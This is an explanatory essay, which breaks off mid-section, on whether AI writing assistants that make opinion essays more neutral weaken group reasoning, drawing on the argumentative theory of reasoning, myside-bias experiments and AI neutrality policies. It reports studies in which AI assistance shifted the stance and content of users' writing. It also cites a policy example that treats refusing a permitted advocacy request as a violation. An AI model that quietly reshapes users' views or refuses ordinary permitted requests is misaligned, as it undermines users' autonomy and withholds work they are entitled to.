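# Does removing one-sided advocacy from human writing weaken collective reasoning?

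## The question, and the three claims it depends on

One-sided advocacy is speech or writing that gives reasons for one answer to a question and leaves out or plays down the reasons against it. Examples include a barrister's closing speech and most letters to a newspaper. Teachers of critical thinking tend to regard it as a fault. The argumentative theory of reasoning holds that people reason mainly to convince one another. Its proponents consider one-sided advocacy useful in groups, because when people who disagree argue for their own answers, the group can do better than its members would alone. AI writing assistants now help with much of what people write. If they make opinion writing more neutral or more alike, they may remove some of the opposing arguments that such groups rely on.

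Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot. One participant pasted in a draft, asked how to improve it "for clarity of thought", and ended up with a less committed essay. In the draft, the participant wrote that a reader could "clearly see" that money was no necessity, and a little later, "yes — money is not needed for happiness". In the finished essay, money is "not strictly necessary", and the closing sentence leaves the answer to the individual and their circumstances. The participant had wavered from the start, though, and had already granted in the draft that people who cannot pay their bills have little room for joy.

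The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among participants who let the chatbot write much of the text than among those who wrote without one. But even the direction of the effect is disputed, because *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that readers thought writers were more extreme and more confident when AI had helped them.

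### Writer, text and group

Bias is in a writer's reasoning, one-sidedness is in a text, and disagreement is between members of a group. They often occur together and are easy to confuse, but any of them can occur without the others. A lawyer with no opinion on the case can write a one-sided brief, and a student with a strong opinion can write a balanced essay because the examiner rewards balance. Six friends who each send the council a one-sided letter in favour of the same plan do not disagree with each other, while two balanced reviewers may disagree about whether to publish a paper.

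An AI assistant that edits an essay can change its stance, meaning the side the text takes (for, against or neutral), or its stance strength, meaning how firmly the text takes that side. Stance neutralisation is a change from taking a side to taking none, or to taking it more weakly. The writer's own opinion need not change. Abdulhai and colleagues had another language model classify the stance of each finished essay. They did not measure the writers' opinions before and after, so the neutral essays may well have come from people with firm views. Röttger and colleagues asked writers to rate their agreement with a proposition before the AI produced anything, so the writers' opinions can be compared with what the text conveys.

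The separation is not perfect. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of writing with AI autocomplete, reports that topics suggested by the AI appear in people's final essays even after accounting for the suggested text they accepted directly. Some of the influence therefore reaches the sentences people write themselves.

What a group loses depends on whether the writer has changed or only the text. In a meeting, an author whose essay came out bland can still argue in person. If the group has only the documents, as with written consultations or peer reviews, an argument that the edit removed is lost unless someone else makes it.

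### Finding reasons and judging them

Myside bias, often called confirmation bias, is the tendency to find and favour reasons for what one already believes. The psychologist Hugo Mercier (2016), in *The Argumentative Theory*, illustrates it with a couple choosing a flat. Martin wants the Brooklyn flat and thinks of its lower rent and his shorter commute. Sarah wants the Soho flat and thinks of its extra space and how long her commute from Brooklyn would be.

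Production is finding reasons for a claim, and evaluation is judging the reasons that others offer. Martin produces a reason when he mentions his commute; Sarah evaluates it when she considers whether it outweighs the larger flat. The distinction matters here because Mercier holds that people are biased and lazy when they produce reasons but demanding and fairly objective when they evaluate someone else's. If he is right, Martin's one-sidedness does little harm as long as Sarah is listening. If people are just as biased when they judge reasons as when they find them, two advocates may argue without taking in each other's reasons.

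A group's argument pool is the set of distinct arguments available to it on a question. Sarah and Martin have a pool of four arguments, which are the rent, the space and the two commutes. If Martin's brother calls to say that the rent in Brooklyn is lower, the pool stays at four because they already have that argument. *Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) cites research in which the direction and strength of the arguments available to a group's members predicted how the group's opinion moved.

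What a group can do with its pool depends on the problem. Some problems, which psychologists call intellective, have an answer that a person who has found it can prove to the rest. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, as Mercier (2025) notes in *Reasoning and Argumentation*, but a 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents. A judgmental problem, such as whether a town should spend its money on a library or a swimming pool, is a question of value or taste, with no answer that anyone could prove in this way.

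Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, place problems on a scale by how demonstrable their answers are, with algebra problems at one end and jury decisions near the other. For an answer to be demonstrable, the members must agree on a system for working it out (arithmetic, say) and have enough information to apply it, at least one of them must know the answer, and the others must be able to recognise it. According to *The more the merrier?*, a paper on group size, the last condition is decisive. If members who failed to solve a problem can still recognise a correct solution, one solver is enough for the group to adopt it, a pattern known as "truth wins", but if they cannot, the solver may lose to the majority.

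Opinion essays mostly lie towards the judgmental end. This makes laboratory findings harder to apply to them, because Mercier and Sperber themselves say the most relevant findings on group reasoning come from intellective problems.

### What has to be true for the worry to hold

The worry is that AI assistance, by removing one-sided advocacy from human writing, makes groups reason worse. It depends on three claims:

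- AI assistance weakens the stances in people's writing, or narrows the range of arguments in it.
- Groups reason better with one-sided contributions than with balanced ones.
- Nothing else replaces what is lost.

The claim about writing has an "or" in it because either effect can occur without the other. An essay can keep every argument but lose its verdict, or keep a strong verdict but support it with the same few arguments as everyone else's essay. The results of Röttger and colleagues suggest something close to the second case, since their readers found AI-assisted writers more extreme and also more like one another. Detecting both effects requires measuring the essays' stance and counting the different arguments they use.

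The claim about groups is that a group of advocates does better than the same people would if each had written a balanced contribution. People who defend this claim sometimes show only that the group does better than a person alone. Mercier and Sperber do argue for the full comparison. They think it is more efficient for each member to look mostly for arguments supporting one solution, and for the others to test those arguments, than for every member to examine all the solutions carefully. They add that the members must disagree and have a common interest in the truth. People who already agree have little reason to attack each other's arguments, so the arguments accumulate without being examined.

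Several things could replace the lost advocacy. Opponents may write without AI. People may say in conversation what their essays no longer contain. A chairman can appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's view whether or not they believe their own arguments. A reader can ask the assistant that softened an essay for the best case on either side. The claim that none of this is enough is hard to establish because it is a negative, and it could be true of written consultations but false of committees.

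The worry fails if any of the three claims is false. It could hold only for some kinds of problem and some kinds of group, which seems more likely than a simple yes or no.

### Twelve reasons: an invented example

In this invented example, a town must decide whether to close its high street to cars. There are six good reasons for closing it and six against. Everybody thinks of two on each side: cleaner air and safer crossings for closing it, and lost trade and traffic moving to the next street against. The other four on each side are harder to find. One reason for closing it is that the water main under the road is due for replacement, so the digging would cost little extra. One reason against is that ambulances use the street as their quickest way to the hospital.

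Six residents write to the council. Suppose three argue for closure and three against, and each finds the two obvious reasons for their side and one less obvious reason that nobody else finds. Each side then contributes five distinct reasons, so the pool holds ten. Now suppose all six write neutral letters, each listing the four obvious reasons. The council receives more reasons in total, 24 rather than 18, but only four are distinct. If all six argue for closure, the pool can hold at most the six reasons that exist on that side, and none against closure.

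| Who writes | Reasons for | Reasons against | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three advocates on each side | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Six neutral writers | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Six advocates for closure | at most 6 | 0 | at most 6 |
| Five advocates for closure, one against | at most 6 | 3 | at most 9 |

The gap between ten and four comes entirely from the assumption that advocates search deeper. If each neutral writer also found one less obvious reason, different from the others', their pool would reach ten too. The assumption has some plausibility, because a person with a case to make has a motive to keep looking after finding the obvious points. Mercier and Sperber also observe that people are often better placed to find arguments for the option they favour because they know things about it that others do not, as the resident who works for the water company knows about the main.

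But the argumentative theory also gives a reason for doubt. If people are lazy when they produce arguments, an advocate may stop at the first two that sound good enough and wait for a reply. Martin does this in Mercier's example. He first says only that his commute would be shorter. After Sarah replies that hers would be longer, he adds that she goes to work twice a week and he goes every weekday. He makes this better argument in response to her, and letters that nobody answers might never include it. The advocates must also find different reasons. If all three on each side think of the same third one, the pool holds only six reasons.

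The example also assumes that both sides are present. If one of the six advocates opposes closure, that person adds three reasons to a pool that had none against it, whereas a sixth supporter would add nothing. The pool can therefore be nearly full even when one side has fewer advocates.

The ten reasons also help only someone who reads letters from both camps and gives good arguments proper weight even when they are unwelcome. A councillor who reads only one advocate's letter sees three reasons, all for the same side, whereas one neutral letter would have given four, two for each side. Mercier adds that the people in a discussion need some shared incentive, even if it is only the wish to get the answer right, because otherwise they have no reason to argue constructively. The count also weights all reasons equally, though four strong ones may serve the town better than ten of which six are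 trivial.

Suppose an AI assistant edits the letters in the case with three advocates on each side. If it adds the other side's two obvious reasons to each letter and keeps the original three, every letter becomes more balanced and the pool still holds ten reasons. If it also drops the less obvious reason from each letter while tidying up, the letters are about equally balanced, but the pool falls to four. The council can therefore learn very little from neutral wording about what it has lost. It would have to know whether the letters still mentioned the water main and the ambulances.

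People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about which of its assumptions hold in practice. One view is that groups of biased advocates reason well, because each side looks for arguments the other would overlook and the exchange eliminates the bad ones. A second is that balanced writing serves a group better, because readers often see only one text, judge it with their own biases and seldom hear a proper reply. The third is that only the range of arguments matters, so a neutral text is harmless if it keeps the less obvious reasons, while a one-sided text that repeats what everyone has already said doesn't help.

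## The view that biased advocates make good groups

The idea that one-sided people can help others find the truth is much older than the psychology of reasoning. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people never feel the force of the other side's arguments if they learn them only from their own teachers, along with refutations. He thought people must hear these arguments from "persons who actually believe them; who defend them in earnest".

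Mill also thought that on most disputed questions each side has part of the truth. His example is Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who attacked civilisation when nearly all educated people admired it. Mill thought the admirers were nearer the truth overall, but that Rousseau had the truths they lacked, such as the value of a simple life. As long as popular opinion is one-sided, he wrote, unpopular truths should have "one-sided assertors" too, because such people are usually the most energetic and the hardest to ignore.

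He thought calm bystanders, rather than the partisans themselves, learn from the clash of opinions, and he conceded that free discussion often makes partisans more sectarian. He also made an exception for mathematics, where he saw nothing to say for the wrong side and thought a good teacher was enough. Mercier and Sperber differ from him on both points. They expect opponents to listen to each other, and much of their best evidence comes from logical and mathematical problems.

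### Why speakers would be biased and listeners demanding

Mercier and Sperber argue that people check what others tell them because listeners who believed everything would be easy to exploit. People consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the message fits what they already believe. Mercier and Sperber call this checking epistemic vigilance. It protects people from lies and mistakes, but it also makes them reject true and useful messages from people they do not fully trust.

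Giving reasons can overcome this problem. In an example of Mercier's, Sarah plans to take subway line A, and Martin tells her to take line B. She may well ignore him, but if he adds that line A wasn't working this morning, she will probably change her plans. She has to take his word for the breakdown, but once she does, she can see for herself that his advice makes sense. Mercier and Sperber hypothesize that human reasoning evolved mainly for exchanges like this one. They use "reasoning" to mean only finding and judging reasons. People reach most of their conclusions without being aware of any reasons, and the theory does not cover those conclusions.

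On this hypothesis, the faults of reasoning look useful. A speaker who wants to convince someone has little use for reasons against their own claim and little need to prepare a perfect case. Mercier and Sperber (2019) explain in *Replies to Critics* that if an easy argument persuades the listener, looking for a better one would waste effort, and if it fails, the listener will usually say what is wrong with it. Listeners, however, lose by accepting a bad argument or by rejecting a good one because they dislike its conclusion. Mercier and Sperber use these different incentives to explain why people produce arguments differently from how they evaluate them.

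Mercier and Sperber's book *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) gives an example of how a group can benefit from biased advocacy. Dogramaci (2020) quotes it at length in *What is the Function of Reasoning?* Two engineers, Ella and Dick, must choose a design for a bridge they will build together. Ella favours a suspension bridge and Dick a cantilever. They could each study the advantages and drawbacks of both designs and then average their ratings. Or Ella could look for the advantages of the suspension bridge and the drawbacks of the cantilever while Dick does the opposite, and they could then debate the choice. With this second approach, each would have to find only half as many arguments.

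One-sided advocacy saves work only if judging an argument is easier than finding one, as Mercier and Sperber acknowledge. They also claim only that the engineers get the same result with less work. To get a better result, Ella and Dick would have to use the time they save to search further, or search harder because each has a side to defend.

There is some evidence that people look harder for ways to refute a claim when they want it to be false. In the Wason selection task, a well-known logic puzzle, people see four cards and a rule about them, and must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. Only about 10% get it right on their own, and a common mistake is to overlook a card that could prove the rule false. Mercier and Sperber describe a version in which the rule was a stereotype about a group of people. When the stereotype was unflattering and about the participants' own group,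 more than half of them chose the right cards, compared with fewer than 20% in every other condition.

### The conditions

Mercier and Sperber argue that bias helps a group reason only when its members disagree but share a common interest. Mercier's 2025 encyclopedia entry adds that members should exchange arguments in an open-minded but somewhat adversarial way.

Group members need to disagree about the question under discussion, but they don't need to disagree about anything else. Mercier and Sperber mention twelve Quakers who campaigned against the British slave trade. All twelve opposed slavery, and they could easily have talked one another into demanding the immediate emancipation of all slaves, which was unrealistic at the time. Instead, their meetings led them to focus on ending the trade. Mercier and Sperber suggest this may be because they still disagreed about the best means.

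The common interest matters because it gives people a reason to concede. If Ella earned a commission on suspension cables, she would have a motive to keep defending her design after Dick had refuted it, and Dick would have a reason to discount what she said.

Exchange matters because speakers learn from objections what they need to address. In one old puzzle, a man buys a horse for, say, $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it again for $90. He has made $20, but some people subtract $10 because he paid more to get the horse back. The psychologists Laura Macchi and Maria Bagassi found that people who had made this mistake did not change their minds when they saw the correct calculation. They needed an explanation that dealt with the mistake itself. Macchi and Bagassi took this as evidence against the theory, but Mercier and Sperber replied that the participants had dealt only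 with an experimenter and had not discussed the problem in a group.

The reply is fair, but it implies a considerable weakness in written argument, since a writer has to guess what each reader has got wrong. Mercier makes a similar point about medicine, reporting that messages recommending flu vaccination have had little effect, while discussion with experts has significantly increased support for it.

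### People who judged their own arguments

The theory requires people to be lax about their own arguments and strict about other people's. This is hard to test, because the other people's arguments may be worse. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, avoided this problem by having people judge arguments that they believed were someone else's but had written themselves a few minutes earlier.

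In the first experiment, 237 people in the United States answered five short logic problems online, choosing one of five answers to each and explaining their choice. Then they saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and an answer and argument attributed to another participant, and could change their minds. On the fourth problem, the researchers presented the participant's own answer and argument as someone else's, and the reminder showed an answer the participant had never given. The false answer was the right one for people who had got the problem wrong, and the most common wrong one for people who had got it right.

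The second experiment, with 174 people, added a step at the beginning. Participants gave a quick, intuitive answer, then had to justify it and could change it. Writing the justification did not help them tell good answers from bad. On the problem that the researchers later manipulated, 13% of those with the right answer and 17% of those with a wrong answer abandoned their answer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers then made the same swap as before.

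In both experiments, about half the participants said afterwards that they had noticed something. The table's lower rows cover only those who had not.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had noticed the swap | 53% | 46% |
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when it supported a wrong answer | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when it supported the right answer | 41% | 43% |
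| Had the right answer before the swap | 41% | 43% |
| Had the right answer at the end | 62% | 64% |

People were stricter with their own arguments when they thought someone else had made them, and they were strict mostly with the bad ones. The results fit the theory well but leave some doubt. The analysis excludes everyone who noticed the swap, and people who had solved the problem were more likely to notice than those who had not (64% against 41% in the first experiment). Those who remained also believed they had given a different answer from the one the argument supported, so some may have rejected the argument out of loyalty to what they took for their own answer. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) starts from the finding that people give their own opinion more weight than other people's when they have nothing else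 to go on.

Loyalty alone cannot explain why participants rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. But everyone judging a bad argument also saw the right answer, presented as their own. They may have recognised it without finding the flaw in the argument. This hardly matters for a group solving a logic problem, because its members also see the rival answers. It matters more for opinion essays, which may have no right answer.

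Trouche and colleagues suggest that people are strict with others' arguments when they disagree with the conclusion. People who agree with a conclusion tend to examine an argument for it superficially, whoever wrote it.

Whether people are also fair when they disagree is more controversial. Mercier and Sperber report a preliminary result in their favour, in which people judged equally strong arguments alike whether the source was trusted or distrusted. But *Susceptibility to poor arguments* reviews several earlier studies in which people rated arguments for their own side as better than arguments against it. In a classic 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies of whether it deters crime. The studies had almost identical methods but opposite results, and each group thought the study that contradicted its view was much more poorly conducted.

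Mercier and Sperber answer that these people were mainly producing counterarguments, even though the experimenters had asked them to evaluate. They may be right, but then it is hard to say what result would show that evaluation itself is biased. In practice, someone reading an unwelcome essay evaluates it and produces counterarguments at the same time. Even if Mercier and Sperber are right, a group benefits only if somebody then responds to the reader's counterarguments, and an essay cannot do that.

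### Why would it pay to persuade people?

Dogramaci accepts that people have a myside bias but denies that Mercier and Sperber have explained why evolution would favour it. A speaker could gain by making others believe whatever suits the speaker, but myside bias leads people to argue for what they themselves believe, and they may not benefit when others come to believe it too. Someone who knows how to get nutritious food may be better off if others learn it, because they will help to produce more, or worse off, because there will be less left.

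He then argues that if the speaker and listener have the same evidence and disagree, the speaker is as likely as the listener to be the irrational one, so winning the argument brings no benefit on average. If the speaker has better evidence and knows it, sharing the evidence is enough, and bias adds nothing. If the speaker has better evidence without knowing it, an argument might reveal this, but the same habit would make people argue just as hard when their evidence is worse.

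Mercier read a draft and replied that both parties do best to start by assuming they are right and let objective listeners sort the true beliefs from the false. But Dogramaci sees no reason to think that people who keep their views when they meet disagreement find the truth together any faster than people who adjust them a little.

He also doubts that the bridge example generalizes. He argues that engineers have to think of unusually obscure considerations, while the reasons for and against most everyday choices are easy to find. When people miss those reasons, he thinks the cause is usually myside bias. He accepts that dividing the search may help with mathematical proofs, where one person might spend a lifetime trying to prove a conjecture and another trying to refute it.

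Mercier and Sperber could reply that many disagreements are about what to do together. Ella cannot build her bridge without Dick, so she has to convince him or give up her design, and the same would be true of a prehistoric band deciding where to camp. Dogramaci's example of two people who disagree about tomorrow's rain leaves this out. His advice to share the evidence also assumes that people can tell which of the things they know are relevant. In the invented example of the high street, the resident who works for the water company might not think of the water main until an opponent complained about the cost of closing the road. These replies give people a reason to argue, but they do not show that a biased search beats an even-handed one, which is what Dogramaci asked them to show.

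Even if he is right about evolution, the claim about groups could still be true, because a habit can be useful in a meeting whatever its origin, and researchers can test directly whether groups that argue do better. But without the evolutionary account, Mercier and Sperber would lose a reason to expect that results from logic problems will carry over to politics and ethics, and that listeners in general will be less biased than speakers. They would need separate evidence for both. Dogramaci's doubt about the bridge does not depend on evolution. If most reasons are easy to find, a group gains little by dividing up the search for them.

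### Biased scientists

In *Illegitimate Values, Confirmation Bias, and Mandevillian Cognition in Science*, Peters extends the argument to research. Many philosophers of science hold that moral or political values are illegitimate in science when they steer an inquiry towards a conclusion the scientist favoured from the start. Peters objects that such values can make the scientific community more reliable even while making an individual scientist less so. "Mandevillian" refers to Bernard Mandeville, whose 1705 fable describes a beehive that flourishes because of its bees' vices.

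Peters imagines five scientists who have four weeks to find the most plausible of five explanations for the origin of life. If all five study every explanation impartially, he expects a shallow search, because nobody cares enough about any one explanation to look for a way round the first evidence against it. If each scientist favours a different explanation, each will look longer for support. When the evidence goes against their explanation, they will question their background assumptions before they give it up. The group can then compare five well-developed proposals, and each scientist can criticise the other four.

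The conditions in this thought experiment are as favourable as they could be. The five biases point in five different directions, everyone criticises everyone, and no one has more power or money than the rest. Peters admits that real science often lacks these conditions. He accepts the usual objection to bias when, for example, pharmaceutical companies fund research and suppress unwelcome evidence. Most of the group must also be willing to change their minds eventually, although he thinks the group can tolerate a few members who never will.

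He adds a medical case from the philosopher Kevin Zollman. In the early 1950s some researchers thought that bacteria caused peptic ulcers, and others blamed excess acid. In 1954 Eddy Palmer reported that biopsies from more than 1,000 patients showed no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the bacterial hypothesis, which was correct. Palmer had used a stain that shows the bacteria poorly, and the mistake did not become clear until the 1980s. If the hypothesis had had more stubborn supporters, they might have kept looking.

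But the acid camp's stubbornness also delayed the discovery, and Peters concludes that dogmatism can do more good among dissenters than among people who already have the consensus behind them. The engineers needed advocates to find the arguments for each design, while the ulcer researchers already had a good hypothesis and needed advocates who would not abandon it after one discouraging study.

### What the view predicts about neutralised writing

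Neither Mercier and Sperber nor Peters discusses AI assistants that make people's writing more neutral, so a prediction about them takes some steps that these authors do not take themselves:

1. People with a view look mainly for reasons that support it, and improve those reasons when somebody objects. This is Mercier and Sperber's own claim.
2. People examine an argument most carefully when they disagree with its conclusion. This is Trouche and colleagues' claim, and their experiments on logic problems support it.
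3. An essay without a clear conclusion gives readers less to disagree with, so they examine its reasons less carefully and raise fewer objections. This is an inference.
4. Writers who meet fewer objections have less cause to look for better reasons. This is an inference from the first step.
5. A group whose members exchange neutralised texts therefore ends up with fewer arguments, and has tested them less, than if the members had argued for their own views. This is an inference from all the others.

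The third step is the weakest because nobody in the experiments judged an argument that led to no conclusion, and a reader with firm opinions may object to an essay's neutrality.

The effect also depends on when the writer uses the assistant. A writer who collects reasons before asking for help with the wording has already searched for them, but one who asks for a first draft may never do so, whether or not the draft takes a side. On Mercier and Sperber's account, a softer tone does harm only if it hides which conclusion the reasons support. The softer wording in the essay on money and happiness would therefore have done a group little harm by itself. Mill would have objected more, because he wanted to hear from people who did their utmost for their side.

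The prediction applies only where the conditions of Mercier and Sperber's theory hold. The loss should be greatest among colleagues who circulate drafts before a meeting, disagree about the plan, want it to succeed and can answer one another. It should be smaller for unanswered letters to a council. The theory therefore gives little reason to prefer one-sided letters in such consultations, even though that is where an AI edit is most likely to remove an argument permanently.

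The bridge example suggests another limit. Ella and Dick benefit from dividing the search because searching is hard work. If an assistant can list the main arguments for both designs in a minute, dividing the search saves them much less work, and their contributions remain valuable only for the information the assistant lacks.

A direct test would use groups whose members disagree about a question. Some groups would read their members' own one-sided texts, and the others would read neutralised versions of their members' texts that contain the same reasons. Each group would then discuss the question and decide. If both sets of groups decided equally well, it would be hard to maintain that a group needs its members to take sides in writing, even if it needs them to do so in conversation.

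## The view that balanced writing serves a group better

A balanced text gives the main reasons on both sides of a question, whether or not the writer ends with a verdict. People who prefer balance to advocacy argue that people judge better when they consider how they might be wrong, and that biased readers will not reliably correct a biased writer. They also point out that many people read only one text on a question and never see a reply to it.

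Balance is different from neutrality. A balanced essay sets out both cases fairly, but it can still firmly prefer one. An essay that gives hardly any reasons and concludes that everything depends on the individual is neutral, but it isn't balanced.

### Considering the opposite

The psychologist Jonathan Baron calls the ideal behind this view actively open-minded thinking. Baron and Streicher (2021) describe it in *Generality of individual differences in actively open-minded thinking* as a set of standards for thinking in general. On Baron's account, good thinkers search as thoroughly as the question deserves, are fair to possibilities they dislike, and are only as confident as their search justifies. Researchers usually measure support for these standards with questionnaires, typically asking, for example, whether people should take into account evidence that goes against their beliefs.

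Uriel Haran, Ilana Ritov and Barbara Mellers (2013) tested whether people who endorse the standards of actively open-minded thinking are more accurate. In three studies, they asked participants to estimate or predict uncertain quantities, and varied how much control participants had over the information they could collect first. People who scored higher for actively open-minded thinking were more accurate, apparently because they collected more information. Scores for persistence and for enjoying thinking did not predict accuracy.

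Findings about estimating quantities may not apply to politics, though. PoliSciData's *Why More Open-Minded Thinking Can Deepen Climate Change Polarization* summarises a research note on whether humans cause climate change, a question with a well-established answer. Political disagreement about it was greater among people who scored higher on a standard measure of actively open-minded thinking. Perhaps some people endorse the standards of open-minded thinking without following them, or following them is not enough when a question divides political parties.

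Baron's 1995 study of thinking about abortion suggests that many people do not accept balance as a standard of good thinking. He asked college students to make notes on the morality of early abortion, as if for a class discussion, and then to evaluate notes by hypothetical students. Most rated a set of arguments more highly when all the arguments were on one side, even if it was the side they opposed. Those who favoured one-sided notes also tended to write them. Baron concluded that myside bias comes partly from people's beliefs about what good thinking is.

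If he is right, teachers could reduce the bias by changing those beliefs, and the bias would seem less like a fixed feature of human reasoning. But notes for a class discussion are a special case. A student who expects classmates to argue the other side may sensibly prepare only one, which is the division of labour that Mercier and Sperber recommend.

The best evidence that considering the other side improves judgement comes from *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984). The first experiment, like the 1979 experiment on the death penalty, used a pair of studies with opposite results. The researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite. The second experiment examined how people test their impressions of someone's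 personality.

In both experiments, getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than asking them to be fair. People asked to be fair may believe they already are, whereas asking them to consider the opposite gives them something specific to check. Besides giving instructions, the researchers used materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable, much as a balanced text does for its reader.

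The technique has also worked on experts. People's estimates tend to drift towards any number they have just been given, an effect called anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that experts who first listed arguments against the number were less influenced by it.

Mercier and Sperber could accept all of this. People need a prompt to consider the opposite only when they have no opponent, because in a debate the opponent provides it. The two views therefore agree that people need to encounter the other side's reasons, but disagree about whether other people can be relied on to supply them.

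Applying these experiments to AI-edited writing raises a more serious difficulty. Lord and colleagues changed how people thought, while an assistant that adds "on the other hand" to a finished essay changes only the text. The writer may accept the addition without thinking about it, and readers may then wrongly conclude that the writer considered the other side. Baron (2019) has studied missing qualifiers and obvious overconfidence as cues to the thinking behind short statements. If assistants add qualifiers to everybody's prose, qualifiers will no longer be much evidence that the author thought carefully.

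### Can readers be trusted to correct a biased writer?

On the argumentative theory, writers can be biased because readers will catch their mistakes. A 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave reason to doubt this. Its participants were 48 students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents, who all read the same mixed evidence. The students found fault with the study that contradicted their view, and both groups reported that their views had become more extreme.

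Edwards and Smith (1996) started from that experiment and found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, thought of more ways to refute them, and judged them weaker. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge (2006) found much the same in two experiments on gun control and affirmative action. Their participants argued against the points they disliked and accepted the ones they liked without much criticism. Participants' attitudes became more extreme, especially if they had strong opinions at the start or knew a lot about politics.

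Mercier and Sperber would partly expect these findings, since they also think disagreement makes people examine arguments more closely. In a group with two sides, somebody will object to every argument. But objections improve the group's conclusions only if they weaken bad arguments more than good ones. That doesn't happen when supporters accept even the bad arguments for their side and opponents reject even the good ones.

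Jarrett, writing for the British Psychological Society, describes a study on abortion that directly tested whether people can recognise a good argument for the side they oppose. Participants had trouble seeing that an opponent's argument was logical if its values clashed with their own. Mercier and Sperber's reply about the death penalty experiment, that participants were busy producing counterarguments, is less convincing here. An argument can be logically valid even if its premises are false, so objecting to the premises doesn't show that the argument is invalid.

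Choosing more intelligent members would probably not reduce myside bias in a group. Keith Stanovich and colleagues concluded in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013) that the size of a person's myside bias has very little to do with their intelligence.

Later persuasion experiments are more hopeful. Lord, Ross and Lepper had asked students to report how their views had changed, and every student had read evidence on both sides, so there was no comparison group. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, randomly varied what people read or watched in three large survey experiments. They found no sign that evidence against people's views made them hold those views more strongly. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock argues from many such experiments that the same information moves people on opposite sides of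 an issue in the same direction, usually by a small and similar amount.

This is consistent with the finding that people rate unwelcome evidence harshly. A supporter of the death penalty can call a study badly designed and still become slightly less confident that executions deter crime. If Coppock is right, the ratings in the older experiments make people seem more stubborn than they are.

His results counter the claim that people ignore the other side, but they do not show that people can tell good arguments from bad, which a group needs its members to do. People who move a little towards whatever they read will also move towards a weak argument, and a group of them may end up closest to the side that wrote the most. Parallel movement also makes an unanswered one-sided text more worrying, because it would influence opponents as well as supporters.

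The 1979 experiment is also a problem for supporters of balance. Each student read one study on each side, roughly what a balanced article would offer, and they were still biased. The later experiments by Lord and colleagues suggest that readers also need something to make them apply the same standard to both sides. A list of pros and cons may therefore reduce bias much less than a reminder such as "If you doubt this traffic survey because it covers only one week, remember that the survey on the other side covers only one week too."

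### Readers who see one text

A one-sided text does least harm when its readers also read the other side. If a council received hundreds of one-sided letters about closing the high street, half for and half against, a councillor who read *k* of them at random would have a 2 × (1/2)^*k* chance of seeing only one side. That chance is 1 in 2 for two letters, 1 in 4 for three, and 1 in 16 for five. If 80% of the letters favoured closure, it would be 0.8³ + 0.2³, or 52%, for three letters and 33% for five. If every letter were balanced, the councillor would see both sides after reading one.

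The calculation assumes that the councillor does not choose which letters to read. When Taber and Lodge let participants choose the sources of the arguments they read, the participants preferred sources likely to agree with them. Reading more hardly lowers such readers' chance of missing the other side. A balanced text puts the other side in front of readers who pick it up for the side they agree with, though they can still skip that part or avoid balanced publications altogether.

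Reading arguments from both sides also doesn't guarantee reading a rebuttal of either. For example, a letter about lost trade doesn't rebut a letter about cleaner air. A single author can put each claim next to the best objection to it, but people writing separate letters will do this only by luck unless they have read each other's.

Mill's objection to second-hand arguments applies here, because a partisan who adds a "some people say" paragraph is likely to present the other side's case weakly. An AI assistant may do better because it has no side to defend. But it lacks the local knowledge of opponents in a particular town, so it may include the obvious points about trade and traffic and miss the one about ambulances.

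People may rely on a single text more often as they put their questions to AI. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, expects intelligent machines to become the main way people get information about politics, by summarising many sources into one answer. A reader of several newspapers can notice that they disagree, but someone who reads only one summary depends on it to include the disagreement.

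### What AI developers and governments ask for

Much of the official demand for balance comes from this concern about AI answers. For human writing, it matters whether the rules cover only what an assistant says for itself or also what it writes for a user.

Stray proposes that answers to questions about controversial topics should aim for maximum equal approval. This means that as many people as possible on each side agree that the answer fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on both sides. An answer that 70% of each side considers fair would meet the equality condition, but 90% on one side and 50% on the other would not. This standard makes sense for an encyclopedia-like answer, but it would be strange for a letter to the council, whose author doesn't need the opponents' approval.

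OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, sets an objective point of view as the default in its October 2025 version. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the assistant should describe the laws, social norms and range of views without taking a stance. If a user asks about slavery, however, it should state clearly that slavery is wrong. OpenAI argues that forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy and that an assistant should help humanity without shaping it.

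Another rule in the same document covers requests for advocacy. In one example, a user asks for an argument for limiting city buildings to three storeys. The approved reply argues for the limit, and OpenAI treats a refusal that mentions the drawbacks as a violation. In a harder example, a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader. The approved reply makes the argument, but only after a reminder that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths.

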